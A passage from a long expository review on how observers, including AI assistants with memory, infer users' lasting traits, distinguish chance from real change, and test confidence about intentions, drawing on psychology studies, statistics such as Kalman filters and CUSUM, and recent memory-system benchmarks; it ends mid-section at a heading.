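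Research has largely failed to support a related claim about people, the actor–observer asymmetry. This is the supposed tendency to explain one's own behaviour by the situation and other people's by their character. Textbooks long treated it as firmly established. Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis combined 173 studies from 113 articles, and Malle and Knobe report that the average effect was close to zero, between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations depending on the statistical model.

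Malle's result doesn't refute the correspondence bias, since people could overrate character when explaining both their own behaviour and other people's. Actors and observers do seem to disagree about how much the actor's behaviour varies. *Perceptions of Behavioral Consistency* describes an experiment in which people rated their own behaviour as more variable than observers did, and the observers were unaware of this difference. A user who reads "you prefer short answers" in an assistant's memory may well reply that it depends on the day.

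### How consistent are people?

How much an observer can learn about people's traits depends on how consistently people behave. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed earlier studies and found that people's behaviour in one situation seldom correlated above about 0.3 with their behaviour in another. Some psychologists and philosophers concluded that traits explain very little. They cite experiments, listed in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Critics question some of these experiments, or define traits in a way that allows for such influences.

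Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that a single act is too noisy to measure a trait. He collected records of people's behaviour and feelings over many days and showed that correlations rose to high levels as he averaged over more events. This rise follows the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists also use to work out how long a test should be.

Suppose that each act reflects the person's lasting average plus an effect of the occasion, and that differences in lasting averages account for a share r of the total variance. Two single acts by the same person then have a correlation of r. Averaging k acts leaves the lasting part alone and divides the variance of the occasion effects by k. The correlation between two such averages is therefore:

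$$r_k=\frac{r}{r+(1-r)/k}=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If r is 0.2, an average of ten acts has a correlation of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or 0.71, with another average of ten. This is also the weight that shrinkage would give to the person's own record. The correlation between an average of k acts and one further act is √(r × r_k), which rises much more slowly:

| Acts averaged | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one further act |
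|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Mischel and Epstein can therefore both be right about the numbers. Traits predict a person's average behaviour well but single acts poorly. If curtness follows a normal distribution and a user was curter than most over ten occasions, there is a 75% chance that she will be curter than most over the next ten. The chance for the next occasion alone is 62%, and even an unlimited record of her past behaviour would raise it only to 65%. An assistant with such a record can reasonably give her short answers by default, but it shouldn't be confident that she will want one on a particular occasion.

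In his 2001 studies, William Fleeson asked people several times a day how they had behaved in the last hour. Over a couple of weeks, a typical person showed nearly every level of every trait. Someone who was talkative on average still had many quiet hours. Yet people's averages were almost perfectly stable from one part of the study to another. Fleeson suggested describing a trait as a distribution of states, which an observer could store as a mean and a spread.

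The formula assumes that the ten occasions are independent and come from the full range of situations the observer cares about. Mischel and Philip Peake raised this problem in 1982, arguing that Epstein had mainly shown that people behave consistently over time in similar situations, which is easier to show than consistency across different ones.

The difference can be large. Suppose a lasting trait accounts for 20% of the variance in curtness, the user's particular way of writing to this assistant accounts for another 20%, and the occasion accounts for the rest. Her average curtness over ten occasions with the assistant would then have a correlation of 0.87 with her average over another ten there, but only 0.43 with her average over ten occasions in another setting, such as e-mails to colleagues. More messages to the assistant could never raise the second correlation above 0.5. If all twenty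 occasions were in different settings, the two averages of ten would have the correlation of 0.71 shown in the table.

### Testing language models for the same bias

Language models learn from text written by people, so they might have picked up people's tendency to blame character for what the situation caused. Researchers have tested this in several ways, but most of the tests don't measure beliefs about lasting traits.

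Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including the fundamental attribution error. Each model read about a manager's controversial action, once as the manager and once as an observer, and rated on a seven-point scale whether character or the situation explained it. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the role made no difference, and GPT-4o scored 0.18. This tests for the actor–observer asymmetry, which Malle's meta-analysis found to be almost absent in people. A model that blamed character equally in both roles would score 0, even if it ignored the situation.

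Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) also had models switch roles in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. GPT-5.1 wrote 200 accounts of failed tasks with deliberately unclear causes. Six models then judged each account twice, once as the AI agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, and had to choose an internal or an external cause each time. In failures between two AI agents, the models blamed circumstances when judging as the agent but blamed the agent when judging as the reviewer in 23% to 31% of cases. In failures involving a human user, they did so in 5% to 29% of cases, and GPT-5.1 had the lowest rate.

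Since the evidence was the same both times, these shifts are inconsistencies. They matter wherever one program reviews another's work. But "internal" here means the agent's own mistake, such as a bug, which needn't reflect anything lasting about the agent. The forced choice also excluded "unclear", which was the correct answer by design.

Li and colleagues then used failures whose cause was known. An agent answering financial questions either lacked the documents it needed (an external cause) or had them and reasoned badly (an internal cause). Three open-weight models that considered both roles identified the outcome correctly in only 43% to 55% of cases. A much smaller model reached 71% after it was trained to state one side's explanation, challenge it against the evidence and reconcile the two. This is a better test of attribution because the causes are known, but it still doesn't test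 for traits.

In *Talent or Luck?* (2025), Raj, Banerjee and colleagues measured how much probability three models gave to effort, ability, task difficulty and luck as causes of a success or failure. Aya-Expanse-8B leaned towards difficulty and luck, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B leaned towards effort and ability. A typical prompt reported that someone had failed her programming class. It included no information that would answer Kelley's questions, so no choice among the four causes could be right or wrong, and a model's overall leaning may reflect little more than which phrases it tends to favour. Low effort may also be a passing state rather than a lasting trait. The comparisons between names are more informative, because when the models explained the same outcome differently for men and women, only the name could have caused the difference.

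In *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026) asked Llama3, Mistral and Gemma whether causes within the person or in the situation matter more for detecting the intent behind social media posts during disasters. All three models underrated causes within the person. However, the question was about the task, so no model had to judge anyone. The study also used "dispositional" to refer to the poster's goal, which is an intention rather than a trait.

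Their example shows why the mistake still matters. During a wildfire, someone posted a link for "anyone with horses that need shelter". Llama3 classified this as a request for help. When it had to state the poster's goal first, it correctly classified the post as an offer.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. Some questions involve orders or coercion, so a model has to consider the pressure of the situation. The models only partly agreed with people, though larger models agreed more. Blaming someone for a single act is different from holding a belief about what they are like.

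Tests that do ask about the person have found a different bias, towards a favourable view. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had five models and two groups of people judge a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. In the comparison with the first group, people rated the physician as about equally eager to help others in both cases (reporting changed the rating by −0.01 on a six-point scale), while every model rated the physician who reported the fraud as more eager, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated the physician who reported as more hostile towards a colleague, while the models' ratings showed small or inconsistent changes.

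The physician is fictional, so nobody can say whether the people or the models were right about the motives. The models' ratings of moral character mostly followed the same order as people's, so comparing only those ratings would not have revealed the disagreement about motives.

*Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern in six models that inferred people's personalities from their behaviour in games. The models overrated socially valued traits and underrated undesirable ones. More games of the same type couldn't show whether a player co-operated out of kindness, calculation or fear of risk. Mischel and Peake raised this problem about averaging within one kind of situation. The suggested remedy is to add tasks of a different kind.

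Conversation may provide even weaker evidence. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) found that LLMs poorly predicted questionnaire items such as "does a thorough job", perhaps because people tend to imply such things rather than state them.

Researchers could test for the correspondence bias more directly by adapting Jones and Harris's design. They could show a model one curt message from a user, with or without the information that she had a deadline, and ask how likely she is to write curtly on a quiet day next month. They could check the forecasts against what real users later wrote. With the numbers used earlier for the office assistant, the right forecast is 38% if she had no deadline, 29% if she had one, and 26% for a user the model knows nothing about. A model that answered 38% whether or not she had a deadline would be ignoring the situation.

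## How can a machine tell a lasting change from chance or a passing phase?

A user's traits can change too. Someone who has written friendly messages for a year may become curt after a promotion and stay that way. An assistant that notices several curt messages in a row has to decide whether to revise what it has stored about her, and it can revise too soon or too late.

### Four explanations for the same five messages

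Suppose the assistant's records show that a user is curt in 20% of her messages, and that at least four of her latest five are curt. There are four possible explanations, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Her next few messages | Her messages next month | Her older messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% curt | 20% curt | 20% curt |
| A passing state, such as a deadline | Mostly curt | 20% curt | 20% curt |
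| A lasting change | Mostly curt | Mostly curt | 20% curt |
| A trait that was there all along | Mostly curt | Mostly curt | Mostly curt, apart from the ones the assistant recorded |

Her next few messages can show that more than chance is involved, but the assistant needs later ones to tell a passing state from a lasting change. She may also have had the trait all along. That is a serious possibility for a new user, because the assistant has no earlier messages to compare. It is also possible if her earlier messages were unrepresentative, for example because she wrote carefully during her first weeks in a new job. A year of ordinary messages makes it unlikely, so the following calculation leaves it out.

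Suppose, with invented numbers, that at any given time there is a 10% probability that she is in a passing state that makes her curt and a 1% probability that she has recently changed for good. In either case, 80% of her messages are curt. The probability that at least four out of five messages are curt is then 74% under either of these explanations and 0.7% under chance. After seeing such messages, the assistant should assign a probability of 85% to a passing state, 8% to a lasting change and 7% to chance.

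The probability that her next message will be curt is therefore about 76%, but for a message next month, when any passing state should be over, it is only 25%. The five messages justify a big change in the short-term forecast and a small one in the long-term forecast, and a system that stores a single estimate for each user can't represent both.

### A run that was likely to turn up

The 0.7% figure, which makes chance look like a poor explanation, applies only to five messages that the assistant picked in advance. If the assistant instead checks the latest five after every message, it has many more opportunities to see such a run by chance. Suppose a user sends one message every working day, or 250 a year, and her rate of curtness stays at 20%. Over a year, the probability that some five in a row will include at least four curt ones is 62%. With four messages a day, it is 98%. Requiring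 all five to be curt reduces these probabilities to 6% and 23%.

Suppose a company has 1,000 such users, each sending one message a day, and 100 of them really become curt during the year. If the assistant records "has become curt" the first time four of a user's last five messages are curt, it will wrongly record this about roughly 560 of the other 900. More than five in six of its entries will be wrong. Many of the users it misjudged will then seem to recover because of regression to the mean.

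An observer that uses Bayes' rule doesn't need a separate correction for repeated checks if it gives a realistically low prior to a change beginning at any particular moment, but an observer that uses a fixed alarm threshold does. Checking many people creates the same problem as checking one person many times, because at least one of them is likely to have an unusual run by chance.

### Streaks that researchers dismissed

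The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real pattern as chance. Many basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this with 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Nearly all took 100 shots from a distance at which they would make about half. On average, the players made 49% of their shots after three hits in a row and 45% after three misses, a difference small enough to be chance. For three decades, the hot hand was a standard example of people seeing patterns in randomness.

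Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a mistake in this comparison and illustrate it with three flips of a fair coin. If you write down every result that comes straight after a head, six of the eight possible sequences give you at least one result. The share of heads among those results is 0 for HTT, HTH and THT, one half for HHT, and 1 for THH and HHH. The average of these six shares is 5/12, or 42%, although the coin is fair. HHH contains two heads that follow a head, but the average gives it the same weight as a sequence with only one result.

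The same bias affects basketball records. A player who always has a 50% chance of scoring and takes 100 shots should, on average, appear to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits in a row than after three misses in a row. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figure for this bias, the average difference in favour of the hot hand rose from 3 points to 13. Of the 25 players for whom they could make the comparison, 19 shot better after hits.

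This doesn't show that most players have a hot hand. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) corrected for the experiment testing 26 people and found only one whose record was clearly inconsistent with chance. He made 16 shots in a row right after missing 15 of 18. They also calculate that this experiment and three others like it were too small to detect realistic amounts of streakiness. Miller and Sanjurjo accept that players and coaches may still see a hot hand that isn't there, or overestimate its effect. The early study was wrong to treat its failure to find streaks as evidence against them, but the data can't show how common streaks are.

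A company could make the same mistake when it measures how long its users' moods last. If it calculates how often each user is curt after three curt messages and averages across users, it will underestimate how long moods last. Pooling everyone's messages greatly reduces this bias. In the coin example, the eight sequences contain eight flips that follow a head, and four of those flips are heads. But pooling also mixes curt users with polite ones. Most of the messages that follow a run of curt messages will come from habitually curt people, so moods will appear to last longer than they do.

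Miller and Sanjurjo also used a permutation test, which avoids both problems. The company would shuffle the order of each user's messages many times and compare the real record with the shuffled ones. Every shuffled record has the same length and the same number of curt messages as the real one, so any extra streakiness in the real record must come from the order.

### How fast should a belief change?

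An observer can move its belief part of the way toward a new observation. The learning rate is the fraction of the gap between them that it closes. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that changes over time, calculates this fraction.

Suppose the assistant gives each day's messages a curtness score from 0 to 10. Let m be its current estimate of the user's underlying level and w the variance of that estimate, which expresses how unsure it is. Volatility, v, is the variance of the real change in her level from one day to the next. Observation noise, s, is the variance of a day's score around her real level. Piray and Daw, whose work on human learning comes up below, write the learning rate α as:

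$$\alpha=\frac{w+v}{w+v+s}$$

When a new score o arrives, the estimate and its variance become:

$$m_{\text{new}}=m+\alpha(o-m),\qquad w_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)(w+v)$$

The learning rate rises with volatility, because old scores go out of date sooner, and falls with noise, because each new score is less informative. At first w is large, so the assistant learns quickly. If it assumes v is zero, α keeps falling towards zero as scores accumulate, and after three years the assistant would barely react to a user who had changed completely.

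If v is above zero, the rate settles at a fixed level that depends only on r, the ratio of v to s. Setting the new variance equal to the old one gives α² + rα − r = 0, so:

$$\alpha=\frac{-r+\sqrt{r^2+4r}}{2}$$

| Volatility divided by noise | Steady learning rate | Independent scores the estimate is worth | Days to reflect 90% of a lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 6.4 | 8 |
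| 1 | 0.62 | 2.2 | 3 |

Suppose the assistant's estimate is 2 and the user has a day that scores 8. At a rate of 0.10 the estimate moves to 2.6, and at 0.62 it moves to 5.7. An assistant with the higher rate will adapt within days if she has changed for good, but it will have a badly wrong idea of her if she was having a bad day.

### Mistaking noise for change, and change for noise

To set its learning rate, the observer has to estimate v and s from the same scores, which is difficult because volatility and noise both make the scores vary. But a real change carries over to the next day and noise doesn't, so volatility makes neighbouring scores more alike.

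The difference shows up in the daily changes in the score. If her level drifts at random and each day's noise is independent, a daily change has a variance of v + 2s. Each day's noise raises one change and lowers the next, so two successive changes have a covariance of −s. Their correlation is therefore:

$$-\frac{s}{v+2s}$$

This correlation is −0.5 if her level never changes and −0.33 if volatility equals noise. A gap of that size takes roughly 70 days of scores to reach two standard errors. When the ratio of volatility to noise is 0.01, the correlation is −0.498, which is almost impossible to distinguish from no change. An assistant that has known someone for two weeks therefore has to assume a ratio or estimate one from other users.

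In a 2007 study, Behrens and colleagues had people learn from rewards during 120 trials in a stable setting and 170 in which the better option kept switching. People learned faster when the better option kept switching. This result may depend on how one measures the learning rate, since *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* found no significant difference with this design when it averaged learning rates from individual trials. The paper suggests that the unequal number of trials may be one reason.

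Experiments of this kind varied the volatility but not the noise, and models have often let only the volatility vary too. Piray and Daw's *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (2020) extended the Kalman filter to learn the volatility as it goes along. But a model that can adjust only its estimate of volatility treats any increase in noise as a sign of change, so it learns faster when it should slow down.

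Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, built a model that estimates both stochasticity (random noise) and volatility (how fast the underlying state changes), then disabled each part in turn. Without the part for noise, the model attributes every surprise to change. An assistant with this fault would rewrite a user's profile after each bad day, especially for users whose behaviour varies most. Without the part for volatility, the model attributes every surprise to noise. When a user really changed, an assistant with this fault would conclude that her messages had become less reliable and give them less weight, just when it needed to learn from them.

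Some people seem to make these mistakes. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026), 2,532 people moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The experiment varied the bird's movement (volatility) and the wind (noise) separately. On average, people correctly learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger.

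Although the average was correct, many people got one of the two adjustments backwards. When the wind was stronger, 349 people learned faster, apparently mistaking noise for change. When the bird moved more, another 315 learned more slowly, apparently mistaking change for noise. Only 526 showed a clear effect in the right direction for both, and the other 1,342 didn't fit any of these three groups. Four short blocks of trials give only a rough estimate of how someone learns, so chance may have put some people in the wrong group.

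### Finding the moment of change

A Kalman filter with fixed settings suits gradual drift. If a user's behaviour changes suddenly, the filter keeps mixing old scores with new ones for days or weeks. A change-point detector looks for the moment when one pattern replaced another, so that the observer can discount earlier scores.

One common detector, called CUSUM, is simple enough to run by hand for the user whose rate of curtness may jump from 20% to 80%:

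1. Start with a score of zero.
2. Add 1 for each curt message, which is four times as likely after the change as before it.
3. Subtract 1 for each other message, which is four times as likely before the change, but never let the score go below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change:

| Threshold | Average number of messages before a false alarm | Average number of messages to detect a real change |
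|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 560 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 2,265 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 9,090 | 9.4 |

Raising the threshold by one point makes false alarms about four times rarer and delays detection by less than two messages. For 1,000 unchanged users who each send 250 messages a year, a threshold of 4 would produce about 450 false alarms a year and a threshold of 6 about 28. That reduction is worth waiting three more messages to detect a real change.

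Subtler changes take much longer to detect. If the user's rate rises only from 20% to 40%, each message provides about an eighth as much evidence on average, so reaching the same level of confidence takes roughly eight times as long. No threshold can eliminate the delay, because the first few messages after a change look just like a chance run.

People do something similar when the quantity they are predicting occasionally jumps. Piray and Daw cite experiments by Nassar and colleagues in which people's learning rates rose after a jump and were lower when the observations were noisier.

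The detector also can't determine whether the change will last. After the five curt messages, a passing state was about ten times as likely as a lasting change. Suppose a passing state has a 20% chance of ending on any given working day, so that it lasts five working days on average. If the user is still curt after ten working days, the two explanations are about equally likely. After 20, the probability of a lasting change is about 90%.

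This calculation depends heavily on how long passing states are assumed to last. A deadline may make someone curt for a week, but a difficult project or an illness in the family can do so for six months. If the company's records include many such cases, 20 days of curt messages are much weaker evidence of a lasting change. An outside fact can be more informative than further waiting. If the assistant knows that the deadline is on Friday, it should watch the messages she sends the following week.

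### What assistants do with outdated memories

Assistants with memory usually store statements such as "cycles to work" and search for relevant ones as needed, rather than using a Kalman filter. They still need some equivalent of a learning rate to decide whether new information should be stored alongside the old statement, merged with it or used to replace it.

*DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested these choices on ten invented users, each with a 15-month history of about 1,772 actions in 16 apps, such as e-mail, shopping and fitness. In these histories, attributes such as a job change suddenly, preferences drift slowly, and habits may revert when their cause disappears, as when someone stops running in the mornings after a marathon. The researchers asked each memory system to describe the user as she was at each of five quarterly checkpoints.

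The systems' scores on this task fell by 4 to 17 percentage points between the first checkpoint and the last, mostly because they did worse on preferences. Xie and colleagues separated facts that had stayed true from facts that had just changed, and no system did best on both. A-Mem ended with the highest score for remembering stable habits, since it adds a linked note whenever a habit recurs. But it merges new statements into existing notes, and its score on newly changed preferences fell from 89% at the second checkpoint to 39% at the last. HippoRAG2 stores new statements next to old ones, and its score fell only from 88% to 63%.

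It can be hard to decide what to keep. In one case, a user's preference for technical white papers and webinars appeared in a single e-mail. A system called SimpleMem reported it correctly for three checkpoints, but lost it as records about workshops and cooking accumulated. By the last checkpoint, the system said she preferred hands-on learning. Xie and colleagues count this as an error because they wrote her profile and know that the preference hadn't changed. For a real user, one e-mail would be weak evidence of a preference, and a careful observer might also have lost confidence in it.

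Xie and colleagues also examined 300 failures for each combination of system and task. In at least 93% of them, the memory had supplied irrelevant, incomplete or ambiguous evidence, so improving the model that answers would not have helped much. A language model classified the failures, and the sample excluded those in which the system cited no evidence.

A system that keeps everything may act on the wrong entry. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, April 2026) presents a benchmark that deducts points when an answer relies on information the user has since changed or withdrawn. Across six memory systems, the average deduction rose from 18 points out of 300 for one-week histories to almost 30 for three-month histories. In one comparison, MemoryOS recalled more of the right information than Nemori but ranked below it after the deduction, because it also reused more outdated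 information.

The researchers read 25 faulty recommendations by the system that did best on that task. Outdated memory caused 16 of them. In one, the system recommended a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. With only 25 cases, the true share of errors caused by outdated memory could be from about 43% to 82%. The sample included only errors, so it doesn't show how often recommendations go wrong.

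Users often don't announce that something has changed. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a user who says he enjoys cycling to work every day and, months later, says he has broken his leg. He never mentions cycling again, but the assistant shouldn't suggest it for this week's commute. The paper's benchmark has 400 cases in which a later remark implies that an earlier one no longer holds. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded correctly 55.2% of the time.

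The result depended strongly on how the user asked. When the later remark concerned the same fact as the earlier one, such as where the user lives, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change in 92% of cases when asked whether the old fact still held, but objected in only 30% when the user's request assumed it did. So a model can report a change correctly when asked about it and still fail to act on it.

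Chao and colleagues found part of the problem in a memory system called LightMem. When a new remark came in, the system found the outdated entry among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it judged that the entry needed an update in only 3.3% of those cases. Without an update, the old and new entries both stayed in memory, and a later search could return either.

Their own prototype, CUPMEM, makes the decision when the new remark arrives. It looks for older entries the remark might affect, including entries on other subjects, and keeps each one, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or uncertain. This raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0% with the same small language model. CUPMEM was much better than Gemini at rejecting outdated assumptions, but worse at applying a change when the user made an ordinary request, such as asking for a commute plan. *When Memory Updates but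 Behavior Does Not* (2026) addresses that weakness by adding a repair step between the updated memory and the draft answer. It raised the score on STALE from .686 to .736, but brought no gain on a harder set of cases.

The broken leg also shows that "outdated" can be the wrong label. The injury is temporary, so the assistant should suspend "cycles to work" until the leg heals rather than retire it. CUPMEM's four options don't include temporary suspension.

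These benchmarks mainly test whether a system misses a change, and much less how often it sees one that didn't happen. In DynamicMem, every action fits the user's profile at the time, so nobody acts out of character by chance. STALE includes a real change in every case and filters out other remarks that might wrongly suggest one. A system that revised its memory at the slightest hint could therefore do well on STALE but annoy real users, for example by concluding from a single salad order that someone had changed their diet.

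### Separate short-term and long-term beliefs

A system can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping separate beliefs about what a user wants now and what she usually wants. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does this with hypotheses written in ordinary language, such as "prefers concise implementation details". During a session, it keeps five hypotheses about what the user currently wants. Each time she chooses one of several answers, it reweights the hypotheses by inverse planning, using a language model to estimate how well each answer would suit her if each hypothesis were true. It skips turns that reveal little about preferences, such as greetings. These uninformative turns made up 49% of all turns in one dataset.

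At the end of the session, the system blends these short-term weights into its long-term memory. If a hypothesis has long-term weight p and a final weight of w in the session, its new long-term weight is:

$$p_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,p+\alpha w,\qquad \alpha=(1-e^{-T})\sqrt{1-H}$$

T is the number of turns the system used. H measures how evenly the final weights are spread, from 0 if one hypothesis has all the weight to 1 if all five have equal weight. A session that leaves the five hypotheses equally likely therefore doesn't change the long-term memory.

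α in this formula is a learning rate, and it can be very high. Suppose "prefers short answers" has a long-term weight of 10%, and a user under a deadline chooses the shortest answer three times. If the session ends with 60% on that hypothesis and 10% on each of the others, α is 0.46 and the long-term weight rises to 33%. If it ends with 90% on that hypothesis and the rest spread evenly, α is 0.80 and the long-term weight rises to 74%. A Kalman filter would settle at a learning rate of 0.80 only if volatility were about three times as large as the noise.

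The formula accounts for how much evidence the session provided and how clearly it pointed to one hypothesis, but not for how many earlier sessions supported a different one or whether all three choices had the same temporary cause. The system reduces the resulting errors by labelling hypotheses with topics, so a preference learned from questions about code is less likely to affect advice about holidays. The labels don't help if the user asks about the same topic after the deadline has passed.

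The separation seemed to help when Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on conversations from 50 real people in the PRISM dataset. After the first 20 turns, it correctly predicted a person's choice of answer 61% of the time, compared with 54% for the best alternative. Accuracy fell to 55% when the system kept only its five current hypotheses, and also when it copied them into long-term memory without blending them. It fell to 51% when the system stopped skipping uninformative turns. On another measure, which compared the system's own answers with those people chose, the version without blending scored higher.

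HyperTrace learns only from choices between answers, so it couldn't use the curt messages themselves. Each person in PRISM also provided only about 24 turns, too few to show what happens to the long-term memory when someone's preferences change after a year.

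## How can confidence about an intention be checked when nobody can see the intention?

To test calibration, an evaluator has to mark each claim right or wrong, but nobody can look up what someone intended. The evaluator therefore needs a substitute for the truth, and each available one measures something slightly different from the intention.

Suppose a user asks the office assistant for last year's budget file, and the assistant is 90% confident that she intends to update it for this year. There are four ways to check this:

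| Substitute | How it would check the claim | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| What she says she meant | Ask her why she wanted the file | Her own account when asked |
| What she does next | See whether she updates the file | Whether an action followed |
| Simulated users with known goals | Give a program this goal and see whether the assistant infers it | How well the assistant interprets the program |
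| Outside judges | Have other people read her messages and guess | How her messages look to others |

### What she says and what she does

The most direct check is to ask the person, but they may lie. An employee who intends to take client files to a competitor won't say so. People can also be sincere and wrong. In the first experiment on "choice blindness", participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Participants pointed out only 13% of the swaps, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, and usually gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The paper also reports signs, including changes in pupil size, that people can detect a swap without saying so. Even if they do, their explanations are still a poor record of why they chose.

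Asking can also change the answer. Researchers have reported that false feedback about a choice can alter later preferences and memories, so the evaluator should ask an open question soon after the event, before revealing what the assistant guessed.

A person's next action is harder to fake than a stated intention, but people often don't do what they intend. Reviews cited in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* found that intentions explain only 18% to 23% of the variation in behaviour. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour, which means intentions explained about 17% of the variation. People probably carry out small, immediate intentions, such as opening a file, more reliably than plans to exercise.

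Suppose the assistant is 90% confident in each of its claims about people's intentions, and 90% of those claims are true. If 70% of people who have an intention act on it, and 10% of those who don't have it do the same thing for another reason, the expected action will follow only 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 64% of the claims. An evaluator who judges the claims by whether the action follows will wrongly conclude that the assistant is overconfident by 26 percentage points.

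If the company only needs to know what the user will do, the assistant can forecast her behaviour instead of her intention, for example "she will edit this file within an hour". What she does then settles whether the forecast was right, provided the assistant doesn't influence her. For example, an assistant that opens the file with this year's date already filled in may cause the edit it predicted.

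### Simulated users and outside judges

An evaluator knows a simulated user's goal because someone wrote it down, but the simulated user may be easier to interpret than a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language-model simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, served by the same AI agent. The simulators gave more information at the start and complained less than the people did. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

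The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. These figures measure completed tasks rather than guesses about intentions, but a confidence level tuned on simulated customers could similarly be too high for real ones. Even when the goal was known, it wasn't always clear whether the agent had met it. When an automatic check marked a task as failed, the human customer judged it successful 70.6% of the time.

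Better prompts may not fix the simulators. When Zhou and colleagues prompted one to behave more like the people in the study, some of its behaviors improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Simulators can also hide differences between groups of users, according to earlier work cited in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026). A sensible compromise is to test widely with simulators and then repeat a smaller, varied set of tasks with people.

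Outside judges can assess real messages, but they see no more of the writer's mind than the assistant does. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts. Six people and five language models then labelled each post. Agreement between the users' own labels and the majority label from either group of judges ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

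The language models' labels matched the authors' own labels better than the human judges' labels did. The models also generally agreed with each other more than the human judges did, which could make their labels look more reliable than they were. Human judges who shared the author's age group, gender and race matched the author's labels better than judges who differed on at least two of these. The choice of judges can therefore favour some users over others. If the judges and the assistant misread someone in the same way, the evaluator will mark a wrong belief as right.

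### Simulating the observed agent

An evaluator can also test the observer's model of an agent without knowing any intentions, by checking whether it would produce behaviour like the agent's. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019; first published in 2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed an automatic version of this predictive check. In outline, it works as follows:

1. At each step, record what the agent does and the probability the model gave to every available action.
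2. Draw an action from those probabilities. Over time, this builds a simulated record of what the agent might have done if the model were right.
3. Repeat this to get many simulated records, such as 50.
4. Score the real and simulated records by how well they fit the model.
5. Reject the model if the real record's score would be very unusual among the simulated ones. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy set the limit at a p-value of 0.01.

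One score divides the probability of the action taken by the probability of the most likely action, then averages the result over all steps. Under the writing assistant's hypothesis that a user accepts 80% of suggestions, an acceptance scores 1 and a rejection scores 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Records of 200 suggestions simulated from this hypothesis would average 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The real user, who accepted 130 of 200, scores 0.74, so the check rejects the hypothesis.

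Whether a wrong model fails the check depends on the score used. Suppose the assistant now predicts that she accepts 65% of all suggestions. Counting acceptances would not reveal a problem, because she accepted 130 out of 200, exactly as predicted. Comparing grammar edits with tone edits would reveal a gap of 50 percentage points, while records simulated from the model would typically show a gap of about 7 points or less in either direction. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy similarly found that a score based on overall frequencies was very bad at detecting wrong models of agents that changed their action probabilities at every step, and they fixed this by adding another score.

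Tests of the method used simulated agents and ran for 10,000 steps at a time, far more than an assistant usually sees. With suitable scores, the method was often almost 100% accurate for agents that ignored what others did. It was less reliable at rejecting wrong models of agents that adapt to others, because some of their behaviour never appeared. If an agent would retaliate against an insult but nobody insults it, a model that leaves out retaliation will pass. Detection improved when the observer chose its own actions at random, which drew out more of the other agent's behaviour.

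Passing therefore shows only that there was no large mismatch on the chosen scores in the situations that arose. The model may still fail in new situations or attribute the wrong intention to the agent. Janice may choose tea because she likes it or out of habit, and if a model that assumes liking and a model that assumes habit predict the same choices, both will pass.

### How little 50 claims prove

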